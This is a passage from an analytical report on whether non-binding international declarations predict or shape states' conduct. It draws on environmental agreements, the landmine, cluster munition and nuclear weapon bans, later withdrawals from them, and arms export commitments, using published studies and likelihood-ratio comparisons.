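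Even so, Norway's experience between 1987 and 2007 suggests that a non-binding promise can have a significant effect even when it requires costly action and the people affected resist, as long as domestic conditions are favourable. Governments can deliberately change some of those conditions. The European Union (EU) adopted binding directives on farm nitrates and urban waste water in 1991, which makes the declaration's influence harder to isolate. But EU policy did not feature prominently in Norway's 1992 action plan for nutrients, so the North Sea target probably mattered more in the early years.

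Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, compared the North Sea with cross-border air pollution and fisheries subsidies. They found that governments agreed on ambitious goals more easily in soft forums than in binding ones, mainly because soft forums have more freedom over who takes part and which sectors they concentrate on. The governments most concerned can therefore go ahead without waiting for the rest. This flexibility mattered more than governments ignoring the cost of complying. It also mattered more than avoiding ratification, which fits Guzman and Meyer's doubts that avoiding parliamentary approval is the main motive for soft law.

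Governments negotiated and prepared binding rules more thoroughly, which made those rules more likely to change behaviour unless negotiators had watered down the targets. That exception complicates any comparison of how well promises are kept. A hypothetical government that makes a non-binding promise to halve a pollutant, but cuts it by only 30 per cent, has broken its promise. It has still cut the pollutant by more than a government that fully keeps a binding promise of 20 per cent. A lower rate of compliance with non-binding promises would therefore not by itself show that they achieve less.

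Ambitious soft commitments also put pressure on reluctant governments when negotiations over binding rules began, though only under certain conditions. The 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution was a treaty, but Isaksen (2018) describes it as initially a flexible framework for cooperation, to which later protocols added legally binding targets. The 1985 protocol required every member to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. Greece, Ireland, Poland and the United Kingdom stayed out of it but signed its 1994 successor, which set different emission ceilings for different countries. They may have signed because of pressure from other governments, or simply because the new terms suited them better.

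### A UN protocol and an EU directive

The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required its parties to freeze emissions of nitrogen oxides, another group of air pollutants, at 1987 levels by 1994. By that year, or the latest earlier year with data, the parties' combined emissions had fallen by 9 per cent, and 19 of the 25 parties had met the target. It is unclear how much the protocol contributed, since emissions might have fallen without it.

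Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines (2003), in *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?*, tried to find out by following 25 European countries from 1980 to 1996. Eighteen had ratified the protocol by the end of 1994, and seven had not, although they belonged to the 1979 convention and had received an invitation to join. The researchers used a method called difference in differences, which in its simplest form is a subtraction:

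estimated effect = change among ratifiers − change among non-ratifiers

This removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one having always polluted more. After allowing for other influences on emissions, Bratberg and colleagues estimated that ratifiers reduced emissions by about 2.4 per cent a year more than they would have without the protocol. That would leave emissions about 11 per cent lower after five years. The result surprised many economists, who tended to think that countries only agree to do what they would have done anyway in their own interest.

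The method assumes that without the protocol both groups would have changed at the same pace, and a second rule that applies mainly to one group can break that assumption. Suppose that 10 of the 18 ratifiers are also subject to a strict EU directive and cut emissions by 4 per cent a year, while the other 8 ratifiers and the 7 non-ratifiers all cut them by 1 per cent. The ratifiers then average 2.7 per cent, and the protocol appears to add 1.7 points a year. Yet among the countries outside the directive, ratifiers and non-ratifiers behave identically, so the protocol has done nothing. (These figures are invented.)

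In *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions*, Tveit and Tørstad (2023) used difference in differences to compare the Sofia Protocol with an EU directive on air pollution. They found that the directive was more effective at reducing emissions, and that the protocol's apparent effect came from the EU rules that overlapped with it. The two effects can be separated because the protocol and the EU had different members. Greece and Belgium, for instance, belonged to the EU but had not ratified the protocol by the end of 1994.

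The protocol was a treaty that states ratified, and its target was legally binding. Tveit and Tørstad call it "soft" in the sense that it relied on managing compliance rather than enforcing it. It set out no sanctions and left disputes to negotiation or any other method the parties accepted. The EU, by contrast, can take a member state to court, and Tveit and Tørstad think its capacity to enforce the directive is a likely reason for the difference. Their study therefore compares two binding rules, only one of which had enforcement behind it. They did not test a non-binding declaration, but by analogy, one that also lacks enforcement might do no better than the protocol.

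Research on the other air pollution protocols is more favourable to agreements without sanctions. Aakvik and Tjøtta studied sulphur emissions in 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002 and estimated that the 1985 protocol reduced them by about 3 per cent a year and the 1994 protocol by about 4 per cent. They also estimated the effects of 1,000 sets of placebo protocols, with randomly chosen countries and years, to check that chance could not easily produce such figures. But Ringquist and Kostadinova had earlier found no significant effect for the 1985 protocol after accounting for which countries chose to ratify. Isaksen estimated how emissions would have developed without ratification and concluded that the 1985, 1988 and 1991 protocols had led to sizeable reductions.

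These results conflict partly because of the methods used. Aakvik and Tjøtta's estimates assume that countries did not start adjusting before they signed, which was also the point in dispute over the IMF. Isaksen identifies early adjustment as a problem too, along with spillovers, in which one country's agreement affects emissions in another. For example, if cleaner technology spreads from members to non-members, comparing the two groups understates what the agreement achieved. There is fairly good evidence that enforcement helped with nitrogen oxides, but it does not show that agreements without sanctions generally fail.

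### What harder terms cost in ratifications

Even if monitoring and enforcement make promises more likely to be kept, fewer states join agreements that include them. Spilker and Koubi studied 220 environmental treaties and 160 countries from 1950 to 2000, recording each year whether countries that had not yet ratified a treaty did so. They classed a treaty as hard if it had at least two of three features: quantitative targets, monitoring or enforcement provisions, and a procedure for settling disputes. The 1992 United Nations climate convention counts as soft because it has only a dispute procedure, while the Kyoto Protocol counts as hard because it has all three.

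A hard design reduced the odds of ratification by almost 24 per cent. Ratification happened in fewer than one in a hundred of the yearly observations, so this makes little difference in a single year, but the effect accumulates over time. If a country has a 5 per cent chance each year of ratifying a soft treaty, it has about a 40 per cent chance of doing so within ten years. For a hard treaty, with yearly odds 24 per cent lower, the ten-year chance is about 32 per cent.

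Ratification also depended on domestic procedures. Countries whose constitutions require a supermajority in parliament were less likely to ratify, while a simple-majority requirement had no significant effect. The predicted chance of ratification was more than twice as high for a soft treaty that needed a simple majority as for a hard treaty that needed a supermajority. Offers of technical or financial help made ratification more likely.

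All 220 agreements were treaties, so the comparison does not include declarations. But it suggests that if governments try to turn a declaration into a treaty with targets and inspections, some endorsers may stay out because of those terms, even if they endorsed the declaration sincerely. States that can retaliate in kind may be less sensitive to such clauses, so the 24 per cent figure may not hold for an arms treaty.

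Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, argue that democracies may be less willing than other states to join treaties with demanding terms, even though many studies find that they join more environmental treaties. Voters can punish a leader who damages the country's reputation by breaking an agreement, so a democratic leader has reason to avoid agreements that are difficult to keep.

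They examined 213 global environmental treaties and classed 104 as hard, using a stricter test than Spilker and Koubi. To count as hard, a treaty needed three of four features: monitoring, enforcement, precise targets and a procedure for disputes. Treaties with a larger share of democracies among their members were less likely to be hard. The coefficient in their main model was −1.74, so the odds of a hard design were more than 80% lower for a treaty with only democratic members than for one with none.

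Böhmelt and Butkutė measured treaty membership in 2006, often decades after the treaties were drafted, so their data cannot show whether democracies softened the texts or joined ones that were already soft. Either way, a democracy's preference for a non-binding text is poor evidence that it intends to break its promise. It may avoid binding commitments because breaking them would have serious consequences. Its acceptance of a hard treaty despite those consequences is more informative.

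### Whether the public cares about legal form

This argument depends on voters minding when their government breaks its word, which researchers have tested with survey experiments. They give randomly chosen groups different information about an international commitment, then compare the groups' opinions of a policy. Chilton and Linos reviewed this research in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* and found that, in American studies, information about international law or norms moved opinion towards compliance by 4 to 20 percentage points.

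*International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (Wallace 2013) reports the experiment closest to this question. It used two national surveys in the United States and varied whether respondents heard about the agreements and how the agreements were designed. According to Chilton and Linos, respondents who learned that torture would violate the country's commitments were roughly 6 per cent less likely to support it. Whether the rules were binding seemed to make little difference. Precise rules, and rules that a third party could enforce, influenced opinion much more.

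Pledges without penalties can also shift opinion. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) asked 2,230 American adults in late 2018 to imagine that their government either had or had not joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent. Respondents then chose between a 25 per cent cut, which would cost the average household $32 a month in higher energy bills, and a 10 per cent cut, which would cost $10. Another experiment, with 1,248 people, varied the size of the pledge.

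| Government's pledge | Prefer a 25% cut to no action | Prefer a 25% cut to a 10% cut | Prefer a 10% cut to no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 74% |
| 10% cut | 76% | 28% | 84% |
| 25% cut | 78% | 65% | 75% |
| 30% cut | 69% | 57% | 71% |

A pledge of 25 per cent raised support for a cut of that size by 14 points when the alternative was to do nothing, and by 29 points when the alternative was a smaller cut. Support rose among both Republicans and Democrats. After a promise of 10 per cent, however, fewer people preferred the 25 per cent cut than when the government had promised nothing. An easy declaration might similarly make a weak policy look sufficient.

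Cost limited the effect of a pledge. In another experiment, with 1,574 people, the price of the 25 per cent cut varied. At $64 a month, the pledge raised the share who preferred the 25 per cent cut to the 10 per cent cut from 27 to 63 per cent. At $128, it raised the share from 19 to 45 per cent, so most people still did not prefer the cut that would have kept the promise.

Tingley and Tomz also told some respondents, chosen at random, that the agreement was voluntary, and this made no difference. This is limited evidence about whether binding status matters, because nobody was told that the agreement was binding, and those not told it was voluntary may have assumed so anyway. The experiment shows the effect of a non-binding pledge compared with no pledge, but not compared with a binding one. Respondents were also told which policies would violate the promise, a reminder voters may not get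 in ordinary life. Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) suggest that emissions targets can supply a simple benchmark for judging politicians, and found in American experiments that candidates who play down climate pledges may lose support.

Campaigners who use international agreements in their work disagree about legal form. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, in *How Activists Perceive the Utility of International Law*, surveyed 111 environmental and 132 human rights professionals at non-governmental organisations. Each considered a newly democratic, middle-income country and imagined first that a binding agreement in their field had never existed, then that a non-binding one had never existed. They rated how each absence would affect their organisation's influence on a scale from −50 to +50.

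Environmental campaigners thought that losing the non-binding Rio Declaration would reduce their influence by about 10 points, and that losing the binding climate convention would reduce it by 8.6 points more. Human rights campaigners thought that losing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights would do about as much harm as losing the binding covenant on civil and political rights. They considered binding agreements more useful only for court cases.

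The agreements in each pair differ in more than legal status. The climate convention deals with one problem, whereas the Rio Declaration covers many, and the Universal Declaration has a standing that few other non-binding texts have. Spilker and Koubi also class the convention as a soft treaty. So the environmental campaigners may have been responding to the convention's subject or institutions rather than to its binding form.

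Public opinion is also only indirect evidence of what governments do. Chilton and Linos caution that voters may not care enough about an issue for politicians to respond, and that people in the comparison group may already know about the law. Results outside the United States are more mixed, with some backlash in countries where international law is highly politicised. In Switzerland, describing emission cuts as an international obligation rather than a national one had little effect on support. These experiments also tested members of the public and campaigners, but officials usually decide whether to break a promise about weapons, and they may know much more about it and answer to different people.

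### When soft promises held

Skjærseth and colleagues attribute part of the advantage of binding rules to intrusive verification and review. Non-binding arrangements can include these too, as Geneva Call's landmine deed did by allowing verification missions, so drafters who leave review out of a declaration give up that advantage unnecessarily. Drafters can also make non-binding commitments precise, and Wallace's results suggest that the public may respond more to precision than to binding status. If a declaration commits governments to "appropriate" measures, it is hard to show that one of them has broken it.

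Other conditions are harder for drafters to control. In the three environmental cases, ambitious soft commitments put pressure on laggards when the issue had political attention and governments broadly agreed on the risks and the options for dealing with them. Alkan Olsson, in *What Role for Soft Law*, similarly concluded that the effects in the climate negotiations depended mainly on political attention, perceptions of the science, and the bargaining power of the states that favoured hard or soft rules. A soft promise is therefore weaker when powerful states want it to stay soft, or when governments dispute the danger it is meant to address.

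Whether a promise is kept also depends on domestic policy. Norway's fertiliser tax shows that a promise can reach national policy and still lose most of its effect in negotiations between two sets of officials. Tveit and Tørstad find that states' enthusiasm for regulating emissions can help explain why some agreements work better than others, and an enthusiastic government may keep its promise whether or not it is binding. A budget or national law that puts a new declaration into effect is better evidence that a government will keep its promise than the endorsement alone, especially if the government adopted it before any binding rule required it to.

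## Pledges by willing states that became weapons bans

Some governments endorse a declaration to start work on a treaty they already want. They did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1996, cluster munitions in 2007 and nuclear weapons in 2014, and each time a treaty banning the weapon followed within three years.

### Leaving a forum that works by consensus

In May 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, finished reviewing its rules on mines. Decisions required consensus, so any participant could block one, and the members agreed only on tighter restrictions. More than 40 states already supported a complete ban, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998). Canada's delegation announced that it would host a meeting of those states later that year.

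Fifty states took full part in the Ottawa meeting in October 1996, and 24 more attended as observers. Canada's disarmament ambassador informed the United Nations that all 50 had endorsed a declaration (Moher, 1996, *Letter dated 16 October 1996 from the Representative and Ambassador of Canada*). In it, they committed themselves to work for the "earliest possible conclusion" of a binding ban but set no deadline. The chairman's separate agenda proposed that ministers meet in Canada no later than December 1997 to sign a treaty, and Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, publicly challenged governments to do so.

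Governments that favoured the ban then wrote it. Austria produced the first draft, Belgium hosted a follow-up meeting in June 1997, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo that September. States with objections could attend but could not block the text. American participation "gave Oslo an unexpected jar", according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, because the United States wanted changes the others would not accept. It never joined the treaty, arguing that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula.

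A treaty made this way can also take effect without its opponents. The mine ban needed ratification by any 40 states, the cluster munitions ban by any 30 and the nuclear ban by any 50. None of the three depended on a pivotal state, meaning one that an agreement needs to achieve its purpose, usually because that state holds the technology. The drawback is that the states with the most weapons can stay out.

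| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Ottawa Declaration, October 1996 | Oslo Declaration, February 2007 | Humanitarian Pledge, December 2014 |
| Endorsers | 50 | 46 | 127 |
| Treaty opened for signature | December 1997, after 14 months | December 2008, after 21 months | September 2017, after 33 months |
| Signatures | 122 in the first two days | 94 in the first two days | 95 by November 2025 |
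| Treaty in force | March 1999, after 2.4 years | August 2010, after 3.4 years | January 2021, after 6.1 years |
| Parties | 162 in 2026 | 112 in 2026 | 74 in November 2025 |

### Who joined the mine ban

*An international ban on anti-personnel mines* lists all 50 full participants at Ottawa and all 24 observers, so the earlier count, which used invented figures, can be repeated here with real ones. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' annual survey, counted 166 states bound by the treaty and 31 outside it. With Lebanon, which joined in May 2026, 167 of 197 states have joined at some point, including five that have since left.

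| | Joined at some point | Never joined | Total | Joining rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the Ottawa Declaration | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Observed at Ottawa | 15 | 9 | 24 | 63% |
| Absent from Ottawa | 104 | 19 | 123 | 85% |
| All states | 167 | 30 | 197 | 85% |

(The table counts the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia as Serbia, and the absent group includes a few states, such as South Sudan, that did not exist in 1996.)

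Of the 167 states that joined, 48 had endorsed (29 per cent), compared with 2 of the 30 that stayed out (7 per cent). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 4.3, slightly higher than in the invented example. Yet an endorsement raises the estimated chance of joining only from 85 to 96 per cent, because most states eventually joined, including 81 per cent of those that had not endorsed.

The 1996 list of endorsers predicted which states would sign the treaty first much better than it predicted which would still be outside it in 2026. In December 1997, 47 of the 50 endorsers signed, compared with 75 of the other 147 states, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9.6. Over the next three decades, most of the remaining states joined.

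The two endorsers that never joined are Iran and the United States. The United States was proposing a General Assembly resolution in favour of a ban at the time of the Ottawa meeting. With so few exceptions, a single state would change the ratio considerably. One more endorser outside the treaty would lower it to about 2.9, and one fewer would raise it to about 8.5. The number of endorsers is also uncertain. Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines* (1997) gives 48, whereas Canada's letter gives 50. If the two states missing from the lower count were Iran and the United States, every endorser joined.

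States that attended the Ottawa meeting as observers joined the mine ban treaty less often than states that did not attend. The nine observers that never joined are Armenia, Cuba, Egypt, India, Israel, Morocco, Pakistan, Russia and South Korea, most of which had a hostile neighbour or a large army to consider. Armenia told the signing conference in 1997 that it supported the treaty but would accept its obligations only if its neighbours did too. The United Nations disarmament office still lists this position as current (UNODA, 2025). Attending without endorsing the meeting's text was thus fairly strong evidence that a state would not join, while absence was almost no evidence either way.

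None of this shows that the declaration persuaded anyone. Canada had planned the meeting for states that favoured a ban, and more than 40 states already favoured one five months earlier. An analyst who knew those governments' positions in May 1996 might have learned little more from their endorsements in October, which is consistent with screening, where the states that sign are those that already agree. The table cannot rule out constraint either, since some endorsers might have lost interest without a public commitment and a date.

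### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

After talks in Geneva failed in 2006, Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. It invited governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of the 49 that came adopted a declaration. The Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Declaration* (2007) committed these states to "conclude by 2008" a binding ban on cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Negotiators would decide later which ones those were, which probably made the text easier to endorse for governments that hoped to keep some of their cluster munitions.

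The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, reported that Egypt, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had expressed reservations and surprised other delegates by endorsing. Four of the six later joined the convention, but Egypt and Finland never did. Six states are too few to support a rate, but they suggest that an endorsement given with reservations predicts joining less reliably than the 96 per cent at Ottawa would imply.

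Only Japan, Romania and Poland declined to endorse the declaration in Oslo (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2007). Japan still joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but Poland and Romania did not. Cluster Munition Monitor 2026, another survey by campaigners, found evidence of new production in both Poland and Romania, among other countries.

At most 44 of the 46 endorsers joined the convention, because Egypt and Finland stayed out. A full count like the one for landmines, or a rate for the non-endorsers, would require the names of the convention's 112 parties, not just the total.

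The nuclear case followed the pattern less closely. Austria launched the Humanitarian Pledge in December 2014, at the third conference on what nuclear explosions do to people. Its endorsers promised to pursue measures to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons", but did not specify a treaty or a deadline. In 2015, a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without a consensus document. Supporters of a ban then went to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote, and in 2016 it voted to open negotiations. The nuclear-armed states and almost all of their allies did not take part. The ban treaty passed on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one.

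Fewer states accepted the commitment as it became more demanding. At the 2015 conference, 160 states endorsed a general statement of humanitarian concern, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The pledge was endorsed by 127 states, and 122 voted for the treaty (TPNW). By November 2026, 101 states had signed or joined it, including some that had not ratified it, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). A year earlier, Shetty (2025) counted 74 parties in *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold*. Norway, which hosted the first humanitarian conference in 2013, drew back once the aim became a ban.

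Since 127 states endorsed the pledge and only 101 states have signed or joined the treaty, at most 80 per cent of endorsers have done so. The share could be as low as 24 per cent if all 70 non-endorsers had signed or joined, but that is implausible. The real figure is surely near the top of that range, though only comparing the two lists of states would give the exact figure.

The vote of July 2017 offers a better test, because voting for a text, like endorsing one, creates no obligation to join. *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article in the *Nonproliferation Review*, sorts all 197 states by how far they had gone by the time of the research. Sixty-eight had ratified, 27 had only signed, 40 had voted for the treaty but not signed, and 62 had done neither. So 82 of the 122 states that voted yes had at least signed (67 per cent), as had 13 of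 the other 75 (17 per cent). The likelihood ratio for a yes vote is only about 2.2, because so many states voted for the treaty and went no further. The absence of a yes vote was stronger evidence that a state would not sign, with a ratio of 0.23.

### Why states support the nuclear ban

The same article asks what separates the states that commit from those that do not. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that reliably accompany an outcome, and examines four conditions:

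- regional pressure, measured by the share of a state's partners in one of 14 regional groups that signed or joined before the treaty entered into force, with 57 per cent as the dividing line;
- membership of a nuclear-weapon-free zone, a regional treaty under which states agree to keep such weapons out;
- a local partner organisation of ICAN, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons;
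- a security cost, which the article assumes for the 44 states that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's.

Eighty-three states faced strong regional pressure, had committed to a nuclear-weapon-free zone and had no such security cost. Seventy of them had signed or ratified. The combination has a consistency of 0.85, where 1 would mean that it always went with commitment, and a coverage of 0.60, so it accounts for roughly three-fifths of the commitment the study measured. Of the 44 states with a security cost, only Kazakhstan had ratified. (Kyrgyzstan, another Russian ally in the Central Asian zone, signed in September 2025.)

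A statistical analysis that counted only ratification supported the same conclusion. Regional pressure and membership in a nuclear-weapon-free zone made ratification significantly more likely, and dependence on nuclear weapons made it less likely. Having an ICAN partner made no significant difference, perhaps because well over 400 of the campaign's 650 partners are in the United States or countries allied with it, where governments are hardest to persuade.

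The finding about security is more convincing than the one about pressure. The study measures pressure on a state by how many of its neighbours signed early, and most of the commitments it tries to explain are those same early signatures. Caribbean states may have signed because their neighbours did, or because they all had few enemies and had long opposed nuclear weapons. Two of the exceptions suggest that the list of 44 is too short. Singapore lets the American navy use its bases and worried that the treaty might forbid the transit of nuclear weapons. ICAN's director blamed American pressure for Argentina's failure to sign. The study counts neither state as having a security reason not to sign.

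States that join the treaty can still want different things from it. *Regional socialization and disarmament preferences*, an article in *Contemporary Security Policy*, examined 130 statements from the treaty's first two meetings, in 2022 and 2023, all but six of them by states. A program called Wordfish placed the speakers along a single line based on the words they used, with no preset meaning for the line. Speakers at one end, such as Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, focused on human survival and past harm. Speakers at the other end talked about verification, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Russia. They included Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, which all attended only as observers. Austria and Ireland, two of the treaty's champions, were close to them.

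The researchers then used the 2022 statements to test what predicted a state's position. Members of nuclear-weapon-free zones leaned significantly towards the humanitarian end, even after controlling for voting with the United States, military spending, wealth, internal conflict and democracy. When the researchers analysed each zone separately, they found the effect in Latin America and, less strongly, in Africa. Those are the two zones with permanent organisations, which fits the idea that working together in an institution shapes governments' views.

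However, some of the Latin American result comes from the method. "Tlatelolco" (the Latin American zone's treaty) and "Latin America" were among the words that most strongly defined the humanitarian end of the line, so merely mentioning the region moved a delegate towards that end. The word "remediation", meaning repair of the damage from nuclear tests, counted towards the security end because Germany used it so often. The study is good evidence that the treaty's supporters differ, but weaker evidence of why they differ.

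Neither study tested the pledge itself. But if region and security predict support this well, an observer who already knows both would probably learn little more from a state's endorsement. For example, an endorsement from a Caribbean island was expected, while one from a NATO member would have been surprising.

### A treaty already intended

These three cases are poor evidence that declarations in general lead to treaties. Their organisers wanted a ban from the start, or soon after, and used the declaration to get it. The Ottawa and Oslo texts were closer to an invitation to negotiate than to a promise about conduct, so endorsing one and later signing the treaty were two steps in a single plan. A declaration on "responsible" use of a technology, written with no treaty in mind, does not belong in the same group. The three cases also leave out campaigns that are still waiting for a treaty,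 such as the one on autonomous weapons.

The declarations may still have helped. The number of states committed to a landmine treaty rose from 50 in October 1996 to 122 in December 1997, and campaigners could hold ministers to a fixed date. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that the Oslo text was nonbinding but "a statement of political will". States completed both treaties on time, although nobody can say how long they would have taken without a declaration.

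### Whether non-members changed their behaviour

China, Russia and the United States have joined none of the three treaties, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. If a ban is meant to stop a weapon from being used, this looks like a serious failure. Supporters reply that a ban stigmatises the weapon and so restrains even states that never accepted it.

The best evidence for this reply is American policy on landmines. In more than two decades outside the Mine Ban Treaty, the United States made no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave more money for clearing mines than any other country. It transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* gives this record and reports that President Trump has since changed the policy. The United States had endorsed the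 Ottawa Declaration, and for many years it did most of what the treaty required without joining. Stigma may explain that restraint, but the country also fought few wars in which such mines would have been much use.

Restraint of this kind has proved easy to reverse. According to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026), a summary of Cluster Munition Monitor 2026, Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped making them, but later resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense. The summary also lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as recent users and 18 countries that produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to, all of them outside the convention. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025.

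No party to the cluster convention is confirmed to have made, transferred or used cluster munitions since joining. This is partly because states that expected to need the weapons had reason to stay out. But 42 members have also destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions they already owned, and under the mine ban 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article that draws on Landmine Monitor 2026. Destroying a stockpile costs money and is hard to undo, so the treaties required a substantial step from these states. Some would no doubt have scrapped old mines anyway, though probably not all of them and not within the treaty's four-year limit.

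Five years after the treaty banning nuclear weapons entered into force, there is no sign yet that it has affected states outside it. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which supports the treaty, reports that all nine nuclear-armed states are investing heavily in their arsenals and that many of the 33 states protected by an ally's nuclear weapons are taking on more direct roles. It argues that each new member adds to the pressure on these states, but their behavior does not yet show this.

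### The states that left

Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions convention on 6 March 2025. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, it was the first state to withdraw from a global humanitarian treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then left the Mine Ban Treaty. Poland's exit was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. UN News (2025) reported that all five governments said Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had transformed their security. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

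Campaigners warned of a domino effect after Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions convention. Five states, including Lithuania, later left the mine ban, which is consistent with that warning. But all five border Russia and faced the same threat, so they might have left the mine ban even if Lithuania had stayed in the cluster convention.

Finland and Poland had endorsed the Ottawa Declaration, but the three Baltic states had not. Two of the 48 endorsers that joined have left, as have 3 of the 119 other members, so endorsers were no more likely to stay. Today 46 of the 50 endorsers and 116 of the other 147 states are members, which lowers the earlier likelihood ratio from 4.3 to about 2.5.

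The two governments' delay in joining was a better warning that they might leave. Poland signed in 1997 but ratified only in 2012, and Finland acceded that same year. They were the last two of the 48 endorsers to become parties, and the only two to leave. Their reasons for hesitating remained after they joined, though a forecaster in 2012 might have thought the hesitation was over. Both had also stayed out of the cluster munitions convention.

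Danger from a neighbour does not always lead to withdrawal. Norway also borders Russia and remains a party to the mine ban. Lebanon joined during a conflict on its territory, and Matúšů (2026), speaking for a Norwegian aid organisation in *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Geneva, 15-18 June 2026*, praised its courage in doing so. The nuclear ban study found that security concerns can override regional pressure to join. The departures from the mine ban suggest that such concerns can also override an existing commitment, at least where a government thinks the weapon would help it against an invasion.

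Ukraine, a party to the mine ban, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations rather than withdrawing, because the treaty does not let a withdrawal take effect while the departing state is at war. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the other parties rejected the suspension at their meeting that December, on the ground that the treaty applies at all times. There are signs that Ukraine had already used mines in 2024 and 2025.

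The five states that withdrew from the mine ban treaty gave formal notice and waited for it to take effect. They could have stayed in and bought mines secretly. Their choice to leave openly suggests that the legal obligation mattered to them even when they no longer wanted it. Their notices also gave other governments a date, a reason and several months to object. A state that loses faith in a declaration has no such procedure, and it can remain listed as an endorser long after it has stopped keeping the promise.

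## Promises of restraint by states that hold or sell the weapons

The bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons went ahead without many of the states that hold the most of these weapons. A state that holds or sells a weapon has to give up a sale, an experiment or a military option to keep a promise of restraint. Its endorsement should therefore be stronger evidence of its intentions than one from a state that would give up nothing.

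A government wins approval as soon as it endorses a declaration, but it usually gives nothing up until it has to refuse an export licence or cancel a test. If others cannot see whether it does so, it can keep the approval without changing its behaviour. Governments have made such promises about arms exports, nuclear tests, nuclear weapons in orbit and missile tests against satellites, and have kept some better than others.

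### From export standards to the Arms Trade Treaty

According to the political scientist Jennifer Erickson, European arms producers were known during the Cold War for selling to anyone. Members of the European Union began developing shared standards in the early 1990s, partly because of revelations that some governments had secretly supplied Iraq with weapons during its war with Iran. In 1998 they adopted a Code of Conduct with eight criteria for export licences, including respect for human rights and the preservation of peace. The Code had no legal force. A Common Position made the criteria binding in 2008, though each government still decided on its own licences.

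In 2001, UN member states agreed by consensus on a Programme of Action on small arms, a non-binding text that dealt mainly with illegal trade. In 2006 the General Assembly called for a treaty on the legal trade, and in April 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote. The treaty, which entered into force in December 2014, restricts exports of small arms and heavier weapons that buyers might use to violate human rights. Because governments had accepted the Programme of Action by consensus, their acceptance could not help predict which of them would join the treaty. The EU Code was the closer forerunner, since Britain led the campaign for the treaty and used the EU's criteria as a model for it.

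All 28 countries then in the EU signed the Arms Trade Treaty. For two of the largest exporters outside the EU, early positions were a poor guide to whether they would join. The United States signed in 2013 but told the United Nations in 2019 that it did not intend to become a party. China abstained in the 2013 vote to adopt the treaty and joined in 2020.

### Whether exporters changed what they sold

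In *Dangerous Trade* (2015), Erickson compared the arms sales of 22 leading exporters from 1981 to 2010 with the human rights records of the buyers. The sales included small arms, such as machine guns, and major weapons, such as tanks. She also used 67 interviews with officials, campaigners, companies and experts, mostly from Belgium, Britain, France, Germany and the United States. *Roundtable 9-14* (Wohlforth, Busby and colleagues, 2017) reviews the book and includes her reply.

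Twenty of the 22 exporters, all except China and Russia, supported the Arms Trade Treaty. But for most of the period, governments gave more weight to economic interests and national sovereignty than to human rights when deciding what to sell. The worst human rights abusers seemed to receive a smaller share of small arms in the mid-2000s, but this pattern disappeared when Erickson ran regressions over a moving series of years. In her reply, she writes that changes in export practice "neither preceded these policy commitments nor, for the most part, followed them".

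The study therefore found little sign of either screening or constraint, and Erickson attributes the endorsements to concern for reputation. Officials told her, unprompted, that they cared how other governments saw them. They hoped for the prestige many states had gained from the landmine treaty, and before 2009 they did not want to be grouped with the United States, then the treaty's best-known opponent. Many doubted that the new rules would do much to reduce conflict or abuse abroad.

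Governments announced these endorsements against the wishes of their arms industries, which went along only once they had no choice. An endorsement can therefore face strong domestic opposition and still be weak evidence of later conduct. Most of the treaty's negotiators came from foreign ministries, which worry more about international reputation than trade ministries do. Elsig and Milewicz found that diplomats' involvement makes states quicker to sign, but not to ratify, which suggests a similar gap between the officials who make a promise and those who have to keep it.

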